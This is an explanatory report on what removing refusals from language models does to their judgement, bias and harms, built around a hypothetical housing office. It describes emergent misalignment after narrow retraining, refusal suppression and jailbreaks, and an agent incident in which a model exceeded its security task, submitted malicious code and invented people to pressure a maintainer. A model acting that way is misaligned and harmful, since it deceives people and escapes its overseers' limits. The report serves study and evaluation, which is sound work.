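Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They did not find comparable behaviour when they retrained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code paired with requests that explicitly asked for flaws, for instance to use in teaching. They suspect the intent the examples imply matters more than the code.

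Other researchers have since produced the effect with many models and subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the Swiss court study. Retraining it on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

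The size of the effect varies widely, though. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) retrained eight open-weight models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 to 0.001 for Qwen3.8. Ministral 3's figure may be too high because the model also lost ability, which can look like misbehaviour. Qwen3.8's could be too low if the retraining method reached only part of its unusual structure. When the models were retrained on insecure code, as in the original experiment, their average rate of misaligned answers to that experiment's eight questions was zero.

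Some of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judging models and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also retrained a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and judged 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. A rate of around 5% may therefore reflect little more than retraining on unusual material.

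The spread also follows a pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that retrained models gave worse answers to prompts that the original model had represented internally as closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Rewriting the examples in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the effect by about half. Models that the researchers only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so the paper rejects the popular explanation that retraining gives a model an evil personality. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was broad but uneven, and partly predictable from the original model's internal state.

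*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misbehaviour carries over more easily from one topic to another than from one kind of task to another. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad summary of a medical letter. General questions about ruling the world are therefore a poor test for a deployer whose model will summarise files.

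### How far the comparison holds

Removing refusals gives a model no examples of malicious behaviour to learn from, and there is no obvious reason it should make the model hostile. Betley and colleagues tested something similar by retraining models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the broad misalignment seen in the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models, by contrast, typically still refused openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones.

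*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports evidence against this. The model tested was a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained for research without the usual safety training. It scored 7% on misalignment before any retraining, with the misaligned answers confined to a few narrow subjects. Retraining it on certain harmless data raised the score as much as threefold. The 7% is hard to interpret because such scores depend so much on the judge, and the researchers did not investigate whether other models do the same. Still, the result is a reason for an organisation to retest an uncensored model after training it further on its own documents.

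The finding that a model's refusals reveal little about its other behaviour does carry over. After retraining, the Gemma 3 12B model that Domingues and colleagues tested refused 2.5 percentage points more often, yet its average shift towards misbehaviour was 0.220. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), a training method that sharply reduced one model's flattery of users also made it refuse harmful requests slightly less. A deployer can't tell from a supplier's refusal figures whether the model still weighs evidence as it did before.

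### Running the same cases through both models

A deployer can test for other changes using its own cases. The hypothetical housing office could run last month's 1,000 files through the original model and the altered one, with the same system prompt, template and compression. It should run each model several times to see how much its results vary between runs. If the original's top 100 changes by six households from one run to the next, a difference of seven between the two models is very little evidence that the alteration changed the model's judgement.

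The office would then compare decisions as well as refusals. The effect of a shift in scores depends on how the software uses them. If the altered model lowered every file's urgency score by the same small amount, the order would stay the same and nobody would lose a flat. But if the office gave emergency help to every household above a fixed score, dozens of families could lose that help because of the same shift. Net figures can also understate how many decisions changed. If 60 households gained help under the altered model and 20 lost it, the total would rise by only 40, but 80 households would have received a different decision.

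Where both models summarised the files, any consistent difference between their summaries is a side effect of the kind Fafuła measured. Where the original model refused a file, there is no earlier summary to compare, so a caseworker has to check the new one against the file itself. The office should also check that summaries keep any uncertainty expressed in the files. If a doctor wrote that an injury "may" have come from a fall, the summary should still include the "may".

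It helps to decide before the test how large a change would rule the model out. Fafuła's second prediction shows why, since choosing a different threshold afterwards led to a different conclusion. The test also needs to include unusual files and formats. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common remedies for emergent misalignment seemed to work in standard tests, but the misbehaviour came back when a prompt contained certain cues. Those cues were hard to guess in advance, so no set of 1,000 files can rule out this kind of misbehaviour.

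A difference between the two models does not show which one is right. In Fafuła's experiment, market prices showed within a week whether each prediction was right, but a housing office may never learn whether it ranked a family correctly. Caseworkers would have to read a sample of the files on which the models disagreed and decide each one themselves, without knowing which model produced which result.

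## Does removing refusals make a model's decisions more biased?

Removing refusals could make a model's decisions more biased in two ways. It could expose existing preferences for some groups over others, which the refusals had hidden, or it could create new bias by changing how the model evaluates people. Exposed bias appears only in answers to questions that the original model refused, while new bias can appear in any decision, including ones the original model made fairly.

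Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests to rank housing applicants by nationality. It refuses 800 and answers 200, and 30% of its answers, or 60, are biased. After its refusals are removed, it answers all 1,000. If 30% of its answers are still biased, it now gives 300 biased answers, five times as many as before, even though the share of biased answers hasn't changed.

If the altered model gave 380 biased answers instead, the extra 80 could be there because the original model had refused the requests most likely to produce biased answers. If 40% of the 800 newly answered requests produced biased answers, those 320 and the original 60 would add up to 380 without any change in the model's leanings. Only the 200 requests that both versions answered can show whether the alteration changed the model's judgement. If the altered model gives more than 60 biased answers to those, by a wider margin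 than chance would explain, it did.

No housing office should rank people by nationality. The hypothetical office asks for a ranking by urgency under the city's rules, which a model has no reason to refuse as discriminatory. If the model refuses none of 1,000 such requests and 30% of its rankings are biased, removing refusals leaves the number of biased rankings at 300, because there are no refused requests for it to start answering. The office's refusals are for files that describe abuse. Removing those refusals would extend whatever bias the model has to those files, but it might also make the list fairer. If most applicants who describe abuse are women, software that mishandles refused files puts women at a disadvantage.

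### Ten groups and a forced choice

The best-known evidence for exposure comes from *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025). A silenced bias is a group preference that a model does not show because it refuses the question that would reveal it. The researchers wrote ten positive descriptions of people (such as "a strong job candidate"), ten negative ones ("a healthcare scammer") and ten neutral ones ("a person who drinks water"). They combined these with 16 categories, such as nationality, religion and body type, and ten phrasings to make 4,800 questions. For each question, the model had to pick which of ten groups best fitted the description.

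Ten open-weight models were tested on the questions, first with their refusals intact and then with their refusals suppressed. The suppression lasted only for the test and left the models' parameters unchanged. The table shows the share of questions that each model validly answered at least once in repeated attempts.

| Model | Unaltered | Refusals suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 12.9% | 94.3% |
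| Llama 2 13B | 17.8% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 27.5% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 60.1% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.9% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | almost 100% |

The answers showed clear preferences. Qwen 14B picked "overweight" for most of the negative descriptions and disproportionately picked Muslims as terrorists. Llama 3.1 8B chose "American" as the nationality of a strong job candidate 91% of the time and "Black" as the race of a prisoner likely to reoffend 56% of the time. With ten options, an even split would be 10% each.

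Himelstein and colleagues measured such preferences by the demographic parity difference (DPD), the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates:

DPD(c, s) = max Pr(g | c, s) − min Pr(g | c, s)

Here c is a category such as nationality, s is a description such as "a strong job candidate", and Pr(g | c, s) is the share of answers that name group g. The maximum and minimum run over the ten groups in the category. A DPD of 0 means the model picked every group equally often, and 1 means it always picked the same one. In the "American" example, the other nine nationalities share the remaining 9% of answers, so the least-picked one gets at most 1% and the DPD is at least 0.90.

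### How much the test itself produced

A DPD of 0.90 does not necessarily mean that a model is strongly prejudiced, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap. For example, a model might assign a probability of 11% to "American" and just under 10% to each of the other nine nationalities. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will say "American" every time and score a DPD of 1.

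A hiring experiment shows how strong this effect can be. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had nine open-weight models compare pairs of résumés that differed only in a short section hinting at the applicant's ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, candidates from one group appeared to win only 39% as often as comparable Anglo candidates, which in a real company would suggest serious discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. Himelstein and colleagues shuffled the order of their groups, which guards against that error but not against exaggerating small leanings.

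Real decisions also require choices. The housing office has 100 flats for 1,000 households, so it must choose some applicants over others. But its files contain much more than the applicant's nationality, whereas the questions in *Silenced Biases* gave the model no other information.

The baseline of equal shares is also crude. The 16 categories include invented words and placeholder names such as "Person A" and "Person B", which nobody has a prejudice about. Himelstein and colleagues report that every distribution they tested departed significantly from equal shares. If that includes the placeholders, a departure isn't evidence of prejudice by itself. The content of the answers is more convincing, since a model without any prejudice seems unlikely to match "Muslim" with terrorism so often. The researchers suggest that later work could use context-dependent baselines.

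The success rates in the table make the method look more reliable than it is. With refusals suppressed, each question got 20 attempts, and one valid answer counted as a success. A model that answered on only one attempt in five would still succeed on about 99% of questions. The figures therefore show that suppression can get an answer to nearly any question, but they don't show how often an altered model would answer in daily use.

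The unaltered models were also given repeated attempts, and the newer ones gave at least one valid answer to most questions. Llama 3.1 8B, the source of the "American" and "Black" examples, did so for 92%. Much of the bias found in that model may therefore have been fairly easy to find without suppressing refusals. The case for silenced bias is much stronger for Qwen 14B and the Llama 2 models, which date from 2023.

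### Exposed or created?

Himelstein and colleagues used BBQ, a standard test of social bias, to check whether suppressing refusals itself distorts the answers. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), BBQ has 58,492 questions with three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". The ambiguous version of each question leaves out who did what, so "unknown" is correct. The score runs from −100 to +100, and 0 means no bias.

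Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed when the researchers suppressed its refusals. Its race score went from −1.15 to −0.48 and its physical appearance score from 15.51 to 15.13. If suppressing refusals created new prejudices, they should have shown up here, so the result favours the view that it exposes existing prejudices instead.

The stable bias scores on this test are only weak evidence that removing refusals doesn't make a model more biased, because the intervention barely reduced refusals. The share of ambiguous questions that the model declined to answer fell from 73% to 69%. When the researchers deleted the "unknown" option, the original model still refused 69% of the time but the altered one refused only 37%, and more extreme biases appeared.

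Those more extreme biases are what exposure predicts, because of how the test works. *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the formula for ambiguous questions:

score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Accuracy is the share of correct "unknown" answers, and r is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A model with r fixed at 0.6 scores 6.2 if it declines 69% of the questions and 12.6 if it declines 37%. The score doubles even though the model's leaning stays the same. A stronger leaning would also raise the score, so the result could come from either fewer declined questions or a stronger leaning.

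The paper's other evidence is mixed. The researchers compared the model's internal states for group choices it preferred and ones it did not, and found them clearly separate even without suppression. They take this as a sign that the preferences were there all along. But the separation was greatest in the model's first layer, which mostly reflects the words themselves, so it may partly come from the different group names in the preferred and rejected answers.

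Himelstein and colleagues also tried a jailbreak, which is text added to a prompt to make a model comply. Two versions of the same jailbreak overcame refusals about equally often but produced clearly different group preferences. Some ways of defeating refusals therefore create bias, or at least change which groups benefit from it. The researchers found that different versions of their own method gave similar answers, which is a point in its favour. An organisation that downloads an altered model can't assume that its supplier removed refusals without adding or shifting bias.

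### Where safety training leaves bias alone

If safety training mostly teaches a model to recognise questions about bias, its underlying biased associations should survive wherever it doesn't recognise one. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do. The researchers gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, caste, accent and country of origin. The prompts took seven forms, from open questions about who should have authority to tasks such as filling in a blank.

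In their leading example, a model refuses to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar (a member of a caste long treated as "untouchable") to lead a temple committee. Yet when it has to complete a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred", it picks "Brahmin".

The overall figures fit this account less well than the example does, because the models gave stereotyped answers more often on the more recognisable task. On the open questions about authority, they refused 16.1% of prompts on average, and 98.0% of their answers followed the stereotype. When completing sentences, they refused 9.7%, and 81.5% of their answers followed the stereotype. All of GPT-5.4-mini's answers to the authority questions were stereotyped, compared with 57.4% of its sentence completions. The clearest case of a model avoiding stereotypes on a recognisable test was Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed them in 15.6%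 of its answers about which of two scenarios was more plausible.

So the paper's claim that models counter stereotypes on recognisable tests and reproduce them elsewhere holds only for some models and tasks. The figures better support the narrower claim that when a model refuses a question about groups, the answer it would otherwise give is usually stereotyped. In that situation, removing refusals would increase the number of biased answers from 60 to 300.

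Kumar and colleagues also found that models refused prompts with negative associations more often than those with positive ones. In the fill-in-the-blank task, they refused 13.6% of prompts that linked a race with something negative and 3.4% of those that linked one with something positive. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) similarly found that 12 models were better at spotting bias when the question was negative. Selection decisions are usually framed positively. For example, an employer asks who the strongest candidate is, and a housing office asks who is in greatest need. Refusals therefore offered little protection in these decisions even before they were removed.

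Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training causes the uneven pattern, citing two versions of Grok 4.1 that they regard as less aligned. These versions rarely refused and gave stereotyped answers to more than 82% of prompts on average. But Grok comes from a different company than the other models and differs from them in training data, size and many other ways, so comparing it with Claude or GPT can't isolate the effect of safeguards. *Beyond Refusal* (2026), a study of software security, argues for comparing two versions of one model for this reason, but adds that even such a pair is not a perfectly controlled experiment.

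### The same model before and after training

Several researchers have instead compared base models, which have had only general training on text, with the finished versions of the same models. The finished versions have also had post-training, which includes teaching the model to follow instructions as well as to refuse.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and finished versions of Llama 3 70B. Asked directly whether black people go with guilt or weapons, the base model gave the biased answer 49.6% of the time and the finished model 8.1%. The models also took an indirect test, matching the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". There, the biased share rose from 64.1% in the base model to 91.4% in the finished one, where 50% would be neutral.

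That result is weaker evidence that post-training hides bias than it first appears, because the finished model seems to have read "black" and "white" as colours, so nothing prompted it to be careful about race. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the finished model's biased share fell to 38.5%, which is below neutral. Housing files contain names, so this test is closer to a housing decision. The model's low score on direct questions came from disagreeing with stereotypes rather than refusing to answer, so removing refusals might leave that behaviour intact.

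Hiring tests show that post-training can itself add group preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested how 29 models chose between candidates for 177 occupations, using CVs that stated each person's gender, race and disability status. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability.

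The base models had smaller group preferences partly because they hardly distinguished between candidates, even by qualifications. The finished models' choices did depend on qualifications. A base model would therefore be a poor choice for hiring, even if it looked even-handed.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found the same mixture in another ten pairs. Post-training made the models better at matching applicants to jobs, but also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. The models' decisions also became more alike. The share of applicants whom all ten would reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and reached 21.7% for the worst-affected group. In the one model family where the researchers could examine the stages separately, the age penalty came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

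An uncensored model is not necessarily fairer to older or disabled people. Removing refusals is supposed to leave the rest of post-training in place, including whatever produced the age penalty, rather than turn the model back into a base model. But the hiring studies do undermine the assumption that the intact model is fair and that any change would make it less so.

### Audits of decisions about people

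In ordinary decision tasks, models tend to answer rather than refuse, and their answers often differ between groups. The clearest recent example is in lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models two versions of each of 8,373 real American mortgage applications. One version kept the home in its original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority. The other moved it to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both.

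Three of the four models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants were buying in a white neighbourhood. Mistral 7B's decisions hardly differed, but when it rejected both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version, which would give an applicant more to fix before reapplying.

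All 267,936 responses contained a usable decision, so there were no refusals to remove. Llama 3.1 8B had refused to guess which of two people had behaved badly in 69% of the BBQ questions when it had no "unknown" option, but it never refused to make a mortgage decision, and it treated applicants unequally. The exposure argument doesn't apply to a lender that already uses this model, because anyone who compares the two versions can already see the bias.

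The gap may not be the same size at a real lender. The models were small, and the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. Agarwal and colleagues also tried instructing the models not to discriminate, and in one case to ignore the neighbourhood's population. These instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

In hiring, the direction of bias has become hard to predict. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) notes that some newer models favour groups that earlier ones disadvantaged. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks, and all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, while all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. It suggests that safety training has overcorrected, but says a clean test would need matched versions of a model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026)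 also found selection rates that favoured minority groups. Some of its models chose between equally qualified candidates when they should have abstained, so being forced to choose does not explain every gap.

A trivial feature, such as the order in which candidates are listed, can affect a model's decisions more than their demographic group does. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) measured the two effects separately in hiring and housing. On its index, where zero means no preference, Claude Sonnet 4.6's housing decisions favoured marginalised groups by 0.16 and the first-listed candidate by 0.84. A housing office that checked only for nationality bias could miss that its model favours whoever is listed first.

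Medical audits also show differences by patient group. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, with the same clinical facts but different patients. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others, and recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* audited three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

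Models do sometimes refuse such tasks. Wang and colleagues left out candidates with less than a high school education because a model might treat them as minors and refuse to assess them. Such refusals seem rare, and they have little to do with a model's bias for or against groups.

### Intact and altered models compared

None of these audits compares an intact model with a version whose refusals have been removed, and no published study appears to have done so for group bias in hiring, lending, medicine or justice. Of these fields, justice has the least evidence of any kind. The Swiss court study compared an intact Llama with an altered one, but only on refusals, disclaimers and the quality of summaries and translations. Fafuła compared decisions and found a shift towards optimism, but studied only decisions about shares.

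The closest test concerns political bias. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked whether removing refusals also removes the Chinese government's position on Taiwan from a model. Ko compared Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and a Qwen model from Alibaba with altered versions of each. Each model and altered version judged 22 pairs of opposing statements in English, traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and simplified Chinese (used in mainland China). The scale runs from −1, full agreement with Beijing's position, to +1, full agreement with Taiwan's.

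The altered Bolt's scores differed from the original's by at most 0.06. The script mattered far more, as the original model scored +0.58 in traditional characters and +0.05 in simplified ones. But the alteration made Bolt more likely to answer "yes" to questions reflecting either side's position. When Ko asked in traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, the probability of a "yes" rose from 22% to 51%. When he asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, it rose from 42% to 60%.

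A tendency to agree could matter a great deal in a decision system. A model with this tendency would approve more households if an office asked "Is this household in urgent need?", but would make more of them wait if the office asked "Can this household safely wait?" Whether that harms one group more than another would depend on the wording and on the case files.

Removing refusals from the Qwen model exposed existing bias and also seems to have changed what the model would assert. The original refused in 23 of 27 open answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the altered version refused in none. Some of the new answers used official terms such as "political turmoil" as if they were neutral, a bias that the refusals had partly hidden. On the yes-or-no statements, the original had almost always answered, so there was little hidden bias to expose. The model's scores on Taiwan still moved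 by 0.21 to 0.34 towards Taiwan's position and away from Beijing's, although the altered version continued to agree in all three scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

Ko tested only one altered version of each model. The supplier of the altered Qwen also stored some of its parameters at higher precision than in the original, which may account for part of the shift. These results don't show how removing refusals would affect a model's ranking of tenants. But they make it implausible that removing refusals always leaves a model's biases unchanged or always makes them worse.

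A four-sentence system prompt stating Taiwan's position had a larger effect than the alteration, bringing the altered Qwen to between +0.93 and +0.97. This is consistent with the failure of anti-bias instructions in the mortgage study, because Ko's prompt gave the model the answers to the questions he then asked, while Agarwal and colleagues asked their models to apply a principle.

### What refusals hide from auditors

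Supporters of uncensored models can fairly reply that refusals make bias harder to find. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, a model that always declines to answer gets a perfect score. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) examines the probabilities that models gave to each option as well as the answers they chose, and reports a case in which abstention hid a consistent leaning towards stereotypes that an auditor would have missed from the score alone.

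Abstention does not always hide bias, though. In five other models in the same study, the probabilities showed no more bias than the answers did. And when a question gives too little information, "unknown" is the right answer, and a fair caseworker would give it too.

Himelstein and colleagues add that a silenced bias might affect everyday use, because a model could work out which group a user belongs to and treat that person worse. They did not test this. Chen and Xiao's results suggest that models can easily work out a person's group but don't necessarily treat that person worse. The models they tested identified an applicant's ethnic background from hobbies and community work about 76% of the time, even without a name. But when the models scored the résumés individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

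The auditors' argument is about testing. Himelstein and colleagues suppressed refusals only during the test and then restored the models. A deployer can likewise suppress refusals in a test copy and keep the intact model in service. That would show the housing office which nationality its model associates with crime. The office would learn more by running its ordinary files twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, because its model already answers those requests and the ranking determines who gets a flat.

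## How do bad outputs become harm, and do human reviewers stop them?

In the hypothetical housing office, a biased ranking does no harm until a caseworker or a program accepts it and denies a family a flat. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls the events between the use of an AI system and an injury the "chain of harm". The study, from a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases in which an AI system did harm or nearly did.

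Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by cause. The most common was AI failure, which accounted for 89 incidents and covers errors, malfunctions and biased output. Refusals mainly guard against misuse, where a user sets out to do harm. In a failure, the system usually mishandles a legitimate request, which a model would seldom have a reason to refuse. The incidents come from a database that depends on press reports, which favour spectacular cases, so routine office errors are probably more common than the sample suggests.

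### From one bad output to many decisions

Harm usually starts when someone accepts a bad output. Hoffmann gives the example of an English test that some immigrants to Britain had to pass. ETS, which ran the test, used voice recognition software to catch people who sat it for others, and two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, and the government used their list to cancel visas and begin deportations.

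The claim that 97% of candidates cheated is hard to believe, but a reviewer who listens to one recording at a time does not see that figure. Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The software could not refuse requests, but that ability would not have helped, because comparing two voices is a legitimate task.

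In the housing office, refusals interrupt this step, but only by accident. If the model refuses to summarise a file that describes a beating, and the software passes the file on, a caseworker has to read it and form an opinion without advice. Once the office removes the refusals, the caseworker gets a summary and may read nothing else. The 100 or so files a month that describe violence then carry the same risk of an unnoticed error as the other 900, which the model never refused to summarise.

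A model can repeat a mistake in every file it scores, while a prejudiced caseworker affects only the files on one desk. In Arkansas, software that set home-care hours for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people on the scheme. Many people complained that they had lost care although their health had not changed, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Refusals prevent repeated mistakes only in the cases a model declines, so a model that refuses one file in ten can still repeat the same mistake in the other nine.

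Acting on an output can do harm even when the output is what the designers intended. Chicago's police used a system that listens for gunfire and alerts officers. According to Hoffmann, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to arrest anyone. A model can stop an action by refusing the request if it recognises the request as harmful, but a request to rank 1,000 households by urgency looks harmless. A program can then use the ranking to send rejection letters to the lowest 850 without making another request to the model.

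An output can also enter the records that people use for later decisions. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks at unfairness on three levels: a model's outputs, the decisions an organisation makes with them, and the inequality in society that builds up from those decisions. Speech recognition, for example, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it for transcripts, those mistakes become part of the official record and can affect judgments. Raman and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens.

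The housing office would run a similar risk with its summaries. If the model summarizes a threat with a knife as "a conflict at home", next year's caseworker may read that phrase in the household's history and never open the original statement. If the model had refused to write the summary, the phrase would not have entered the record. But a model with its refusals intact can also write softened summaries. In the Swiss court study, the unaltered model probably wrote more of them than the altered version did, so removing refusals might even improve the record at this step.

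### Old instructions for Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X under its own account. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI apologised and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

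xAI then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025), a blog, reproduces the three that the company blamed. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. With these instructions, Grok tended to echo extremist users instead of disagreeing with them.

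The company also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", Wccftech reported. That seems fair if it means nobody had changed the model's parameters, but the model did write the posts, and its training did not stop it. Musk said Grok had been too compliant. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) adds that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Grok's training probably contributed too. xAI's explanation rests on its own experiments, and it was convenient for the company to blame a few lines of old code.

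A content safeguard suits this kind of harm well because each post was offensive on its face. A filter on outgoing posts could have caught each one without checking the others. By xAI's account, nobody had removed any refusals. A few sentences of instructions were enough to loosen the bot's behaviour, and it published its replies without anyone reading them first. A deployer that tests a model only before launch would miss a change like this, so it needs to retest whenever the instructions change.

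### An agent that went beyond its task

An agent, a model that works through many steps and can operate other software, may do harm without anyone acting on its output. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what attackers could do with new models, gave seven models a security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. As was normal in its security tests, AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' runtime filters against dangerous security work.

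AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

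The evidence does not establish that the missing filters caused the agent's behaviour. AISI's list of contributing factors omits them, but includes the agent's persistence, a hard task that setup errors sometimes made look impossible, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of any instruction to stay within the simulated network. The setup errors are only a partial explanation, because the agent sometimes went beyond the task even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI does accept that its configuration enabled the behaviour to some degree, and a filter might have blocked some of the steps. Researchers would have to run the same challenge with the filters on and off to find out how much difference they made.

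It would also have been hard for the model to refuse only the harmful part, because the request itself was legitimate. AISI wanted the agent to solve the challenge, and nobody had requested the route that caused the harm. A model that refused the whole challenge would have been useless for the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the task in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. So a deployer can't rely on a model's correct answers about harm to predict what it will do halfway through a long task.

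The incident also included a form of feedback, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that agents in later runs found and used. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

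### Job applicants and biased advice

A caseworker has much less reason to suspect a recommendation from the office's own software than the maintainer had to suspect code from strangers. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such recommendations when they are racially biased. The experiment, with 528 American adults recruited online, is the largest of its kind.

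In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs for one of 16 jobs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and these four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth was unqualified. After one round without advice, each participant did three rounds with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI model. The advice favoured neither group in one of these rounds, was moderately biased in another, and in the other recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real models had ranked similar CVs.

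Participants chose three of the four qualified applicants, so they always picked two from one group and one from the other. The table compares how often they picked two white applicants with the share of recommendations that favoured white applicants.

| Advice | Better-paid jobs: advice | Better-paid jobs: people's choices | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
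| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately for white applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Strongly for white applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately against white applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Strongly against white applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With no advice or neutral advice, people showed no significant preference for either group. They copied a moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and corrected an extreme one only slightly. Wilson said in the university's press release, quoted by HR Dive, that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious. So if removing refusals slightly shifts a model's leanings, reviewers are unlikely to notice and correct it.

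Participants who doubted the recommendations were surprisingly poorly protected from their influence. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for better-paid jobs when the advice was strongly against white applicants than when there was no advice. Hiring experience made no significant difference either.

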